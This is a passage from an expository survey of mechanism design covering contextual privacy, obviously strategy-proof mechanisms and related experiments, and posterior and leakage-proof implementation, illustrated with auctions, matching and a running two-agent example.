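In *Contextual Privacy*, Haupt and Hitzig (2022) report that the second-price rule satisfies contextual privacy when the planner can question agents anonymously. So do its extension to several objects and, under extra conditions, market-clearing prices. In all three, a seller announces prices and responds to total demand. Two standard methods of assigning people to places, deferred acceptance (which produces stable matchings) and top trading cycles (which lets people exchange what they hold), do not satisfy contextual privacy, with or without anonymity.

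To ask questions anonymously, the planner needs a ballot box or something like it, and agents have to trust that she can't tell who gave which answer. When she questions agents one at a time, an agent can work out what she knows about him just by remembering what he told her.

### What cryptography would change

Cryptographic techniques called secure multiparty computation let the agents compute f jointly without revealing their reports. The planner learns only the outcome, so her consistent set contains every profile that leads to it, whether or not that set is a product set. Contextual privacy then does not limit which rules she can carry out. A trusted third party who collected the reports and announced only the outcome would have the same effect.

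Even cryptography can't hide what the outcome reveals. When the planner chooses y for Ann and Bob, everyone who knows f can infer that Bob is B2. If the planner asks Bob first, she learns only this, so cryptography wouldn't reduce what she learns. This is because Bob's two answers lead to different outcomes, B2 to y and B1 to x or z. Haupt and Hitzig show that questions reveal no more than the outcome does if and only if the possible answers to each question lead to sets of outcomes that don't overlap. If the planner asks Ann first, y can follow either of her answers, and the planner learns more than she needs.

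Cryptography would help with the rules that fail, such as the second-price rule, but it has drawbacks. Haupt and Hitzig point out that participants who don't understand the method may not feel any safer, and cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp's users believed that their messages were encrypted end to end. The designers of an early large-scale use, an auction among Danish sugar beet farmers, wondered whether they had needed the full power of cryptography. Gao and Tang add that some auctions leave no time for the extra computation. In every round of a spectrum auction, for example, the auctioneer may have to solve a hard problem about which broadcasters would interfere with one another.

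## Mechanisms whose best strategy is obvious at every step

By asking one question at a time, a planner can learn less about the agents and make it easier for them to see that reporting honestly is their best strategy. People often miss this even when honesty is a dominant strategy. In the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, applicants can do no better, for practical purposes, than to rank jobs in their true order of preference, and the organisers tell them so. Yet *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) cites a survey in which 17% of applicants said they had submitted a different ranking.

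John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found a similar problem in the laboratory in 1987. They told each bidder how much a prize was worth to him and had him bid in 30 auctions of the same format. Standard theory predicts that the final price will equal the second-highest value in both ascending and sealed second-price auctions, because choosing a sealed bid amounts to choosing the price at which to quit an ascending auction. In the ascending auctions, 76% of final prices equalled the second-highest value. In the sealed auctions at most 20% did, and prices were still far from that value after 30 rounds.

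### The worst case of honesty and the best case of a lie

Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the object at 10 and considers bidding 11. If he bids 10 and someone else bids 15, he gets nothing. If he bids 11 and the highest other bid is 3, he gains 7. The best outcome of bidding 11 is therefore better than the worst outcome of bidding 10. To see that bidding 10 is still best, he has to compare the two bids for each possible highest bid by the others. Doing so shows that a bid of 10 also gains 7 when the highest other bid is 3, and that bidding 11 changes the result only when he would win at a price of 10 or more.

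In an ascending auction he doesn't need to do this. Suppose the price is 8. If he leaves, he gets nothing. If he stays and plans to leave at 10, he either wins for less than 10 or gets nothing, so staying can't be worse than leaving. Once the price is above 10, he gets nothing if he leaves, and if he stays he can win only at a loss.

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) turned this contrast into a general definition. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where an agent could first depart from it to another strategy, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying. The best and worst results are taken over everything the other agents might do that is consistent with what the agent has seen. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every type of every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

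When values are private and agents answer in public, one at a time, the consistent set makes the condition precise. Suppose the planner questions agent i at history h, and let Θ−i(h) contain the lists of the others' types that are still possible. Golowich and Li require

ui(f(θi, θ−i), θi) ≥ ui(f(θ′i, θ′−i), θi)

for any two remaining types θi and θ′i that would answer differently, and for any two lists θ−i and θ′−i in Θ−i(h). Payments count as part of the outcome. An ordinary dominant strategy requires the inequality only when the two lists are the same.

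Because the lists can differ, the condition becomes easier to satisfy as Θ−i(h) shrinks. When a bidder writes a sealed bid, Θ−i(h) still includes rivals' types that would let him win at 3. Once the price in an ascending auction has reached 8, a rival with a value of at least 8 is still competing or has only just left, so nobody can win at 3. Two mechanisms that implement the same rule can therefore differ in whether honesty is obviously the best strategy.

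### The order of questions for Ann and Bob

The rule f from the running example can't have an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, because truth-telling isn't a dominant strategy under f. The efficient version, in which the planner chooses x at (A1, B2) and Ann pays Bob one unit whenever the outcome is z, may have one. Bob's payoffs under the efficient version are as follows.

| | Ann is A1 | Ann is A2 |
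|---|---|---|
| B1 tells the truth | 2 | 1 |
| B1 claims to be B2 | 2 | 1 |
| B2 tells the truth | 2 | 1 |
| B2 claims to be B1 | 2 | −7 |

In each column the truth is at least as good as the lie. But if Bob reports first, or in a sealed envelope, he doesn't know which column he is in. Either type might get 1 from the truth in one column and 2 from the lie in another, so honesty isn't obviously his best strategy.

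If the planner asks Ann first, honesty is an obvious best strategy for both agents. A1 gets 2 from telling the truth and at most 1 from lying, while A2 gets at least 4 from telling the truth and 0 from lying. The planner needs Bob's type only if Ann is A2. Only the right-hand column then remains, and neither of Bob's types gains by lying there.

The example also shows why the revelation principle fails for obvious strategies. A planner who replaces the sequence with sealed reports merges Bob's two columns. Xiong (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, attributes the failure to the lack of a property called additivity. Comparisons of averages have this property, because if the truth is at least as good as a lie on average within each column, it is also at least as good on average over both. The test for an obvious strategy compares the worst case from telling the truth with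 the best case from lying, which can hold in each column but fail when the columns are merged. Xiong proves that for additive concepts, which include dominant strategies and a version of Bayesian equilibrium, planners can implement the same rules with simultaneous reports as with questions in sequence.

### What an agent has to understand

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent can recognise it as dominant without reasoning case by case. Such an agent knows what choices he may face and which outcomes could follow them, but not how the outcomes depend on the others' moves. The strategy must therefore be dominant in every game that he could confuse with the real one. For example, he can't tell a second-price auction from a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid, because in both he either wins and pays no more than his bid or loses and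 pays nothing. Overbidding can be profitable in a third-price auction, so he can't be sure that bidding his true value is best. Li also shows that a planner can carry out any rule that can be implemented in obviously dominant strategies by promising each agent only what that agent could check, which matters if an auctioneer might cheat.

Obvious strategy-proofness also gives some protection against collusion, since no group can lie in a way that leaves all its members strictly better off. If a group could, some possible result of lying would be better for the first member to lie than some possible result of honesty, which the definition rules out. Under the contract for beginners and experts, two beginners gain by both claiming to be experts, so no order of questions can make honesty obvious to them.

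For sales of a single object and similar yes-or-no allocations with payments, Li finds that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a personal-clock auction. In such an auction, each agent chooses, possibly many times, between a sure result and a tentative one whose price keeps getting worse for him. The US Federal Communications Commission used this format to buy broadcasting rights from television stations in a spectrum auction that ended in 2017. It made each station an offer that could only fall, and a station could quit at any step and keep its rights. To decide which offers to lower, the commission had to solve a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints. Few stations could have checked the calculations, but any station could see that it should quit once the offer fell below what its rights were worth.

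Obviousness and contextual privacy are separate properties. The ascending auction implements the second-price rule and makes each bidder's best strategy obvious, but the rule is not contextually private when there are at least three bidders. The first-price rule is contextually private, but its bidders don't have a dominant strategy.

### Experiments

Li tested the theory on 144 people at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of either a sealed second-price auction or an ascending auction. Each bidder's value was a random amount between $10 and $110, shared by the group, plus a private amount between $0 and $20. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant. The highest bidder won only if their bid beat the second-highest by more than a hidden amount of up to $3, and the winner paid the second-highest bid plus that amount.

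Finally, the groups played ten rounds of a serial dictatorship with four cash prizes worth up to $1.25 each. Some groups submitted ranked lists, and others chose in turn from the prizes that remained. Honesty is a dominant strategy in all six formats, but it is obvious only in the ascending auctions and when people choose in turn.

| | Sealed bids or lists | Ascending price or choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
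| Standard auction, rounds 1–5: average price error | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10: average price error | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5: average price error | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10: average price error | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship, rounds 1–5: wrong outcome | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Serial dictatorship, rounds 6–10: wrong outcome | 28.9% | 6.7% |

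The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. These gaps are large compared with the profit of about $4 that an honest winner could expect. Li later ran the serial dictatorship once with 404 new people and prizes of up to $15. The outcome was wrong in 40% of games with lists and 8% of games where people chose in turn.

In other laboratory experiments, people have repeatedly bid more honestly in ascending auctions than in sealed ones. Economists disagree about why. Li notes that two research teams attribute the gap in the serial dictatorship to loss aversion rather than mistakes. Someone who hates to miss a prize he was hoping for may deliberately put one he is more likely to get at the top of his list.

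An experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) is a more direct challenge. Ascending and sealed auctions differ in several ways, so the experiment changed one feature at a time. In one format, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price clock apply them. This is strategically the same as a sealed auction, and honest bidding isn't obviously the best strategy in it, but adding the clock removed about half of the gap in bidders' errors between sealed and ascending auctions. Letting people bid live on the clock, which makes honest bidding obviously best, removed only another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing bidders when their rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40%. Live bidding did help in the first rounds, before people had any experience.

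Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, offers an explanation. Suppose bids are in whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and a bidder values the object at $3.50, so his dominant bid is $4. To compare $4 with $7, he has to consider highest rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but to compare $4 with $5, he has to consider only a rival bid of $4, against which $5 wins at a loss. Every other bid is worse than the neighbouring bid closer to $4, so he can reach the best bid through easy comparisons. A rising clock draws attention to these comparisons, whether or not bidders can act on it. If Zhang is right, a planner can get much of the benefit of an ascending auction by showing people how their sealed bids play out.

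### Declaring smaller and smaller sets of types

Since the revelation principle fails, a planner can't find out whether a rule has an obvious mechanism by testing sealed reports alone. But Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, prove that she only needs to consider gradual revelation mechanisms, in which agents speak one at a time. At each turn, the agent narrows the set of types he hasn't yet ruled out to a smaller set that contains his own. These mechanisms are trees of questions like those for contextual privacy.

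Golowich and Li show how to search these trees. They call a yes-or-no question obvious if, given the types still possible, every result of a true answer is at least as good for the agent as every result of a false one. An obvious question remains obvious as the set of possible type profiles shrinks, because the agent has fewer cases to compare. The planner can therefore ask any obvious question she finds without making another one stop being obvious. If she can continue until a single profile remains, whatever the answers, she has built an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. If she reaches a set of several profiles with no obvious question to ask, the rule has no such mechanism. With Ann and Bob's efficient rule, she can start with Ann but not with Bob.

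Given a table of every type's payoff at every reported profile, this method takes less than quadratic time in the size of the table, while checking for dominant strategies takes linear time. The table can be enormous, since 30 agents with two types each have more than a billion profiles. If the rule treats the other agents' types interchangeably, a much smaller table is enough, and the method is still fast.

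Golowich and Li also consider rules described by a logical circuit, which can be far shorter than a table. For these rules, deciding whether honesty is a dominant strategy is co-NP-complete, and so is deciding whether the rule has an obvious mechanism. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm answers such questions quickly in every case, but when the answer is no, it always has a short proof. If a rule has no obvious mechanism, the proof is a set of profiles at which the planner gets stuck.

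### Rules that no order of questions makes obvious

Many well-known rules with dominant strategies can't be implemented by a mechanism whose best strategy is obvious at every step. Li proves this for top trading cycles, a rule for exchanging houses in which each owner points to the house he likes best and owners who form a cycle trade. Suppose each of three owners prefers both of the others' houses to his own, but the planner doesn't know which he likes best. The first owner asked to choose between the other two houses may end up keeping his own if he answers truthfully, because the other two owners may trade with each other. If he lies, he may get his second choice, because its owner may want his house. The worst outcome of telling the truth is therefore worse than the best outcome of lying, so telling the truth isn't obviously his best strategy.

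Suppose the planner questions owner 1 first, and he prefers house 2 to house 3 and house 3 to his own. If he answers truthfully, owners 2 and 3 may want each other's houses, and he keeps his own. If he instead claims to prefer house 3, owner 3 may want his, and he gets house 3. The best outcome from lying is better for him than the worst outcome from telling the truth, so truth-telling is not obviously his best strategy. The same argument applies whichever owner she questions first.

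Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that, in general, no mechanism can implement a stable matching rule and make the best strategy obvious at every step. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2024) notes that such a mechanism does exist under some assumptions about preferences. The medical clearinghouse uses a version of a stable matching rule, so its organisers may not be able to make honesty the obvious best strategy just by questioning applicants in sequence.

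Bade and Gonczarowski look for efficient rules with obvious mechanisms in three settings where efficient rules with dominant strategies are well known. In the first, a committee chooses a number, such as a tax rate, and each member has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. Choosing the median ideal rate makes honesty a dominant strategy, but not an obvious one. The first member to reveal anything could do worse by being honest, if the others all want the rate he likes least, than by lying, if they all share his ideal.

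Choosing the lowest ideal rate does have an obvious mechanism. The planner starts at the lowest possible rate and asks each member in turn whether it is his ideal. If everyone says no, she moves up to the next rate, and she stops at the first yes. Suppose she reaches 2% and asks a member whose ideal is 5%. If he lies and says yes, the rate is 2%. If he says no and keeps answering truthfully, the final rate will be between 2% and 5%, which is at least as good for him.

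In general, the efficient rules that give everyone an obvious best strategy at every step are what Bade and Gonczarowski call "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". One member can choose any outcome in a central range, but needs approval from more of the other members the further the choice lies outside that range.

An ascending auction of one object gives bidders an obvious best strategy, but separate ascending auctions of two objects may not. Suppose a bottle of wine and then a violin are for sale, and a bidder values the wine at 4 and the violin at 2. When the price of the wine is 3, he should stay. But if he leaves, he might get the violin for nothing, and if he stays, rivals might outbid him for both, so staying is not obviously best. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that no efficient auction of two or more goods in which losers pay nothing is obviously strategy-proof. Li reports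 that when the goods are substitutes and bidders' types are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism still achieves at least half of the efficient total value on average.

For allocating houses that nobody owns yet, the efficient rules that are obviously strategy-proof are more varied. At most two people at a time hold claims that they can trade with each other, while others may wait for a particular house that they will get if nobody with a better claim takes it. The simplest of these rules is serial dictatorship, in which people choose in turn. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) shows that, without transfers, serial dictatorship in a random order is the only mechanism that is obviously strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric among the agents.

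### Letting agents reason about some cases

These limits are severe partly because the definition assumes that agents can't reason case by case at all. Suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority, and the first to vote prefers a. Since b may win if he votes honestly and a may win if he lies, honest voting isn't obviously his best strategy, whatever order they vote in.

Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, divide the agents into groups. For each combination of strategies his own group might play, an agent compares worst and best cases only over the strategies of everyone else. Agents might be able to reason this way if they talk to their group beforehand. Putting everyone in one group gives ordinary dominance, and putting each agent in a group of his own gives Li's definition.

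Suppose voters 1 and 2 form a group and vote simultaneously, and voter 3 votes after seeing their votes. If voter 1 prefers *a* and voter 2 votes for *a*, an honest vote by voter 1 ensures that *a* wins. If voter 2 votes for *b*, a vote for *b* by voter 1 ensures that *b* wins, so honesty can't do worse. The same reasoning applies to voter 2, and voter 3 can see whether his vote matters. Honesty is therefore obvious with respect to this partition.

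Ferraioli and Ventre describe a related notion in which each agent can reason case by case about k of the others. When the planner wants to finish a set of jobs as early as possible on machines whose owners privately know their costs, these mechanisms do little better than those with an obvious best strategy unless k is very large.

### Hard games with obvious strategies

A strategy can be obviously dominant and still be hard to find. If White can force a win from some chess position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because even its worst case is a win. Yet Li notes that strong players often miss forced wins that computers have found.

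A player may have to plan far ahead to see that a strategy is obviously dominant. Pycia and Troyan therefore propose a stricter condition, strong obviousness, under which a player can't count on his own later moves or on anyone else's. Serial dictatorship meets this condition because each person moves only once. An ascending auction doesn't, because a bidder who values the item at 10 and stays in at 8 might later forget to leave at 10. But he only needs to look one step ahead, since at each price below his value he can plan to bid once more and then quit, and revise the plan when the next price comes.

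Ferraioli and Ventre study a stricter version in which the agent plans his next k moves and assumes the worst about what he will do afterwards. If each agent's type is a single number and his outcome, apart from payments, is yes or no, the planner can ask him at most k + 2 questions that affect his result, and the last can matter for only one of his types. An ascending auction with many price steps would therefore need bidders who plan many moves ahead.

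The definition leaves out other difficulties besides planning ahead. In a Sudoku puzzle with one solution, nobody else moves, and filling in the right digits is obviously dominant, even in the strong sense. Conversely, Zhang describes an easy game that fails the definition. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Raising your number by one always earns you one more, so you should pick 10. But picking 10 can earn you as little as 10, while picking 9 can earn you as much as 209. Zhang proves that no sequential version with the same outcomes and dominant strategies is obviously strategy-proof.

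## What agents learn about one another before the outcome is fixed

When the planner questions Ann and Bob in public, whoever answers second knows more than they would with sealed reports. Under f, this does no harm if Bob answers first, because Ann does best by reporting honestly whatever he has said.

If Ann answers first, f is no longer implemented, because B1 lies after hearing A2 to get y instead of z, and B2 lies after hearing A1 to get x instead of y. Ann still tells the truth, since A1 prefers x to y and A2 prefers y to x. The outcome is x when she is A1 and y when she is A2, as in the first equilibrium of the ballot. The average total payoff falls from 5 to 4.5, and A2 bears the loss, getting 4 instead of an average of 6.5.

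### One constraint instead of several

Sealed and open reports differ in how many incentive constraints Bob has to satisfy. Suppose that, before reporting, an agent of type θi learns which of several sets the others' types lie in. Honesty must then be his best report for each set E that he might learn about:

Σ p(θ−i | θi) [ui(f(θi, θ−i), θ) − ui(f(θ′i, θ−i), θ)] ≥ 0, summing over the θ−i in E.

If the agent learns nothing, only the total over all the sets has to be at least zero. The total is at least zero whenever every part is, but it can also be positive when one part is negative. An agent who knows less is therefore easier to satisfy, so a planner who keeps agents ignorant can implement at least as many rules. Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, give this as the main reason so many rules are Bayesian incentive compatible.

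Under f, B1's constraint only just holds when he gives A1 probability 1/2, so any hint about Ann's type will break it. His probability for A1 has to average 1/2 over the hints he might receive, so if some hints raise it, others must lower it.

To find what the planner gains by keeping Ann's type from Bob, suppose Bob always knows it and there are no transfers. The planner's best rule is then to choose x whenever Ann is A1, y at (A2, B2), and a coin toss between x and z at (A2, B1). B1 values the coin toss at 1, the same as y, so he has no reason to pose as B2. B2 values it at −3 and prefers y, so he has no reason to pose as B1. The average total payoff is 4.625, so keeping Ann's type from Bob adds 0.375.

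Keeping agents uninformed doesn't always help the planner. Bergin and Sen's multi-stage mechanisms work only because a responder draws conclusions from the other agents' reports. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian 2026) studies a principal who chooses what agents will learn at the same time as she writes their contracts, when the agents also take actions she can't see. In one example, she earns strictly more by disclosing everything than by disclosing only part of the information or none.

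### A proposal that gives Ann away

Bob may learn Ann's type before anyone has reported. Suppose that each knows their own type and that the planner has announced f but not yet asked for reports. Ann may then suggest that they drop f and take x.

A1 would suggest this, because she gets 2 from x and expects 1.5 from f. Bob would agree, because either of his types gets 2 from x and expects 1 from f. A2 would never suggest it, since x is worth nothing to her. But if A1 always speaks up, Bob can conclude from Ann's silence that she is A2. When the planner then asks for his report, B1 claims to be B2 and gets y instead of z. The outcome is x when Ann is A1 and y when she is A2, as if she had answered first in public. A2 loses even though she has said nothing and the rule she likes is still in place.

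Holmstrom and Myerson use the example to show that agents may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. A rule is incentive-efficient if no other incentive-compatible rule makes some type of some agent better off without making any type worse off. The rule f meets this condition because it has the highest total payoff of all incentive-compatible rules when the four types are equally likely. However, f isn't durable. A rule is durable if, at every type profile, the agents would not unanimously vote to replace it with any alternative mechanism an outsider might propose.

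The two properties are compatible because Ann's proposal changes what is common knowledge. Holmstrom and Myerson proved that one can test whether an incentive-compatible rule is efficient by looking for improvements only on events that are common knowledge among the agents. (*Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends the result to agents whose beliefs need not come from a prior.) Before anyone speaks, it is common knowledge only that one of the four profiles has occurred, so an improvement must suit all four types, and x doesn't suit A2. Once A1 has made her proposal, it is common knowledge that Ann is A1. On that smaller event, A1 and B2 prefer x to f, and B1 would get x either way.

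The unravelling depends on when the agents commit. Before Ann knows her type, she expects 4 from f and only 1 from x, so she would refuse to give up f. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, finds more generally that agents who agree on a mechanism before they learn their private information can reach an incentive-efficient outcome. If they bargain over the mechanism afterwards, the bargaining reveals information, which may restrict what they can achieve. But he also finds at least one set of bargaining rules under which agents who already know their types can reach the same incentive-efficient outcomes as agents who committed earlier. So whether the agents keep f depends partly on who may propose what, and in what order.

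Holmstrom and Myerson prove that efficient durable rules always exist. In the example, A1 could propose something better for herself than f, but nobody has such a proposal to make under the rule with the coin toss. A1 already gets x under that rule, and Bob reports honestly even if he is sure that Ann is A2.

### Agreements that nobody wants to revise

Green and Laffont had a related worry about contracts. People negotiating a contract usually talk first and sign only when nobody has anything to add. Before signing, each person hears what the others have said and can still take back his own statements, so the agreement has to satisfy everyone given what the talks have revealed.

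Take a mechanism in which two agents make their moves openly. A rule is posterior implementable if some mechanism produces it in an equilibrium where no agent wants to change his move after seeing the other's. For every pair of moves mi and mj that the agents might make, and every alternative m′i,

E[ui(g(mi, mj), θ) | θi, mj] ≥ E[ui(g(m′i, mj), θ) | θi, mj].

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each agent averages over all the moves mj that the other might make, instead of conditioning on the actual move. Ex post incentive compatibility conditions on the other's type θj rather than his move. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) point out in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* that posterior implementation coincides with ex post implementation if the mechanism publishes everybody's type, and with Bayesian implementation if it publishes nothing.

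The rule f is not posterior implementable, whatever messages the planner allows. When Bob is B1, the outcome has to depend on Ann's type, so A1 and A2 must send different messages. After seeing A2's message, B1 wishes he had sent B2's message and obtained y.

In other problems the choice of messages makes a great difference. Green and Laffont study two partners who must decide, without transfers, whether to go ahead with a joint venture. Each has a private signal, and the venture is worth more to both of them when either signal is higher. For example, suppose that the signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the venture is worth

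θi + θj/2 − 0.75

to partner i. Doing nothing is worth 0.

If the partners announce their exact signals, they reveal too much, because partner 1 then knows what the venture is worth to him. He wants it to go ahead only when θ1 + θ2/2 exceeds 0.75, so any border between going ahead and stopping must follow the line where he is indifferent. It must also follow the line where partner 2 is indifferent. The two lines cross only where both signals are 1/2, so no border can follow both, and the decision can't depend on the signals at all. Feng and colleagues found this difficulty for ex post incentive compatibility. It also means that the revelation principle fails here, because some rules are posterior implementable but not by truthful direct reports.

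Coarser messages solve the problem. Each partner says only "yes" or "no", and the venture goes ahead if both say yes. In equilibrium, each says yes if his signal is at least 0.4. If the other partner has said yes, the other's signal averages 0.7, so the venture is worth 0.4 + 0.35 − 0.75 = 0 to a partner at the cutoff. He is indifferent, and a partner with a higher signal wants to go ahead. If the other has said no, a partner's vote can't change the outcome. A partner with a signal of 0.5 might regret his vote if he learned that the other's signal was 0.45, since the venture would then be worth −0.025 to him, but he learns from the vote only that the other's signal is at least 0.4.

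The partners can do a little better if partner 1 has a third message:

| | Partner 2 says "no" (signal below 1/2) | Partner 2 says "yes" (signal above 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 says "no" (signal below 3/8) | stop | stop |
| Partner 1 says "you decide" (signal between 3/8 and 5/8) | stop | go ahead |
| Partner 1 says "yes" (signal above 5/8) | go ahead | go ahead |

Partner 2's answer matters only if partner 1 says "you decide". Partner 1's signal then averages 1/2, so partner 2 is indifferent at a signal of 1/2, where 1/2 + 1/4 − 3/4 = 0. Partner 1's choice between "no" and "you decide" matters only if partner 2 says yes. Partner 2's signal then averages 3/4, so partner 1 is indifferent at 3/8. Partner 1's choice between "you decide" and "yes" matters only if partner 2 says no, which makes the cutoff 5/8.

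On a square with θ1 along the bottom and θ2 up the side, the border between stopping and going ahead is a descending staircase. It runs down at θ1 = 3/8, across at θ2 = 1/2, and down again at θ1 = 5/8. Green and Laffont proved that every posterior implementable rule in their model has this form. Except on the border, the venture goes ahead with one of at most two probabilities, a higher one above the staircase and a lower one below it. Along each step, the partner whose signal stays fixed must be indifferent, on average over the step, between stopping and going ahead. Green and Laffont allow the partners' signals to be positively related but assume only two partners and two decisions.

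The proof starts from what a partner does after seeing the other's message. If the venture looks worthwhile, he wants the highest probability of going ahead he can still bring about, and if it doesn't, he wants the lowest. Higher signals always make the venture look better, so each message must come from a single interval of signals. A message from a higher interval makes the other partner more optimistic, which lowers his cutoff, and these falling cutoffs form the staircase.

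In the example, the combined gain averages 0.216 with the yes-or-no vote and 0.223 with the extra message, compared with 0.25 if the partners could see both signals. Green and Laffont suggest that more messages will usually bring the decision closer to the efficient one, but they don't prove it. More messages also reveal more, which makes it harder to keep everyone satisfied.

A lottery between two posterior implementable rules need not be posterior implementable, whereas a lottery between two Bayesian implementable rules is always Bayesian implementable. Green and Laffont give an example with two signals per player in which both unanimity and a dictatorship by player 1 are posterior implementable. Under a lottery between them, player 2 would sometimes want to change his message after learning player 1's.

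Posterior implementation and durability are different requirements. Under a durable rule, the reports may still reveal enough to make an agent want to change his own report. Conversely, Green and Laffont see no obvious reason why every posterior implementable rule should be durable. A single agent who wants to change his report prevents posterior implementation, while only a unanimous vote can overturn a rule that isn't durable.

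Posterior implementation can succeed where ex post implementation fails. Jehiel and colleagues describe two bidders who each have a pair of signals, pi and ci, with the object worth pi + ci cj to bidder i. A second-price auction has an equilibrium in which each bid combines the bidder's two signals. If the seller publishes the bids, a bidder learns only that the other's pair of signals lies on a line, because a low p with a high c leads to the same bid as a higher p with a lower c. He can work out the average c along that line, but this gives him no reason to change his bid. If he learned the other's exact signals, he might find that the object was worth more than he thought and wish he had bid higher. When the seller has to sell to one of the two, the only ex post incentive-compatible rules ignore the bidders' signals.

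How much a planner can publish depends on the problem. Green and Laffont credit Paul Milgrom with observing that, in a second-price auction, publishing the second-highest bid would not make any bidder want to change his own, but publishing all the bids generally would.

### Moves that leak

The planner may be unable to control what agents see. Bidders in online auctions can eavesdrop on the network, and traders with fast connections see orders before slower traders do. On blockchains, users can inspect pending transactions and act before they go through. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026) ask in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* which outcomes a planner can guarantee despite such leaks.

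In the model, one or more agents move at each stage of a game, and everybody sees the moves from earlier stages. When several agents are supposed to move at the same time, some of them may see the others' moves before choosing their own. Each agent knows whose moves he can see, but he may be unsure who can see his. The planner doesn't know who can see whose moves, so her rules can't depend on it.

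An equilibrium is leakage-proof if agents can still follow it whatever leaks and whatever they believe about the leaks, so an agent who sees another's move early has no reason to change his own. Sealed reports under f are not leakage-proof, because Bob will lie if Ann's report leaks. Asking Bob first and Ann second is leakage-proof, because only one agent moves at each stage and nothing can leak.

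Häfner and colleagues prove that a planner gains nothing from using a game in which agents exploit leaks but the outcomes are still the ones she wants. If a game gives every type of every agent the same expected payoff under every pattern of leaks, then deleting the moves that no type would ever make leaves a game that has a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs. The theorem applies to any social choice rule that names a single outcome at each type profile, because such a rule also fixes the payoffs.

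The proof uses leaks that are very rare but let one agent see everything when they occur. Because leaks are so unlikely, the other agents play almost as they would if leaks were impossible. The agent who sees everything must still get no more than the payoff fixed for his type, so he can't profit from what he sees. As the leaks become rarer, the others' play approaches an equilibrium of the game without leaks, and nobody could gain by spying on that equilibrium.

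Leakage-proofness is a weaker requirement than posterior implementation when a game has several stages. Häfner and colleagues show that an equilibrium is leakage-proof exactly when, at each stage, every agent's planned move is still his best after he has seen the others' moves at that stage. He may well regret it at a later stage. When Bob answers before Ann, B1 regrets his honesty as soon as she says A2, but he can no longer change his answer. In the negotiations Green and Laffont had in mind, he could take it back, and f would fail. So f is safe with binding answers, provided the planner asks for them in the right order.

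The example also shows that a leakage-proof equilibrium need not be ex post incentive compatible, because leaks reveal moves that others are making now, while the ex post condition is defined for an agent who knows everyone's type from the start. An ex post equilibrium is always leakage-proof if agents don't randomise, but it may not be if they do. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium both choose at random. This equilibrium is trivially ex post because there are no private types, but a player who sees the other's choice can win every time.

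Economists have long treated the first-price sealed auction and the descending (Dutch) auction as the same game, because in both a bidder just chooses the price at which he is willing to buy, but the two differ if a bidder can see a rival's sealed bid before making his own. Suppose two bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that without leaks each bids half his value in equilibrium. Bidder 1 values the object at 0.8 and bids 0.4. Bidder 2 values it at 0.5 and would have bid 0.25, but he sees the other bid, offers 0.41 and wins, even though he values the object less.

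In a Dutch auction that questions one bidder at a time, bidder 2 plans to accept at 0.25. When the price is 0.41, he knows only that bidder 1 hasn't accepted a higher price. That gives him no reason to change his plan, because it was already his best plan for the case in which the price fell to 0.41. Bidder 1 then accepts at 0.4, which ends the auction before bidder 2 can react.

A seller with one object, facing bidders with independent private values, can earn as much on average from a leakage-proof auction as she could if nothing leaked. A second-price auction with a suitable reserve price achieves this if the bidders' values come from the same well-behaved distribution, and a suitably designed Dutch auction works for other distributions too.

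With several units for sale, leakage-proof auctions can earn more than dominant-strategy ones. In Gershkov and colleagues' auction of two units, the best Bayesian revenue is slightly above the best dominant-strategy revenue, and Häfner and colleagues achieve the Bayesian revenue with four public questions. The seller asks bidder 1 whether he has the highest of the three types, and then asks bidder 2 the same. She next asks bidder 1, if he said no, whether he has the middle type, and finally asks bidder 2 the same. Each bidder's best answer depends on what he has heard so far, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy, but a leak would reveal nothing new because the questions and answers are public. With four types, three bidders or three units, leakage-proof auctions may fall short of the Bayesian optimum.

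Some mechanisms fail whichever agent reports first, because the second can gain by lying after learning the first report. For example, Myerson's trading plan needs confidential reports, since a seller with a cost of 0 would lie if he knew the buyer's value was 5, and a buyer with a value of 5 would lie if she knew the seller's cost was 0. In the dominant-strategy version of the plan, learning the other's report gives neither trader a reason to lie, but the budget balances only on average.

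These results assume that agents agree on how likely each pattern of leaks is. If they disagree, a seller who knows what each of them believes can earn more than she could without leaks.

### A mechanism that agents use again and again

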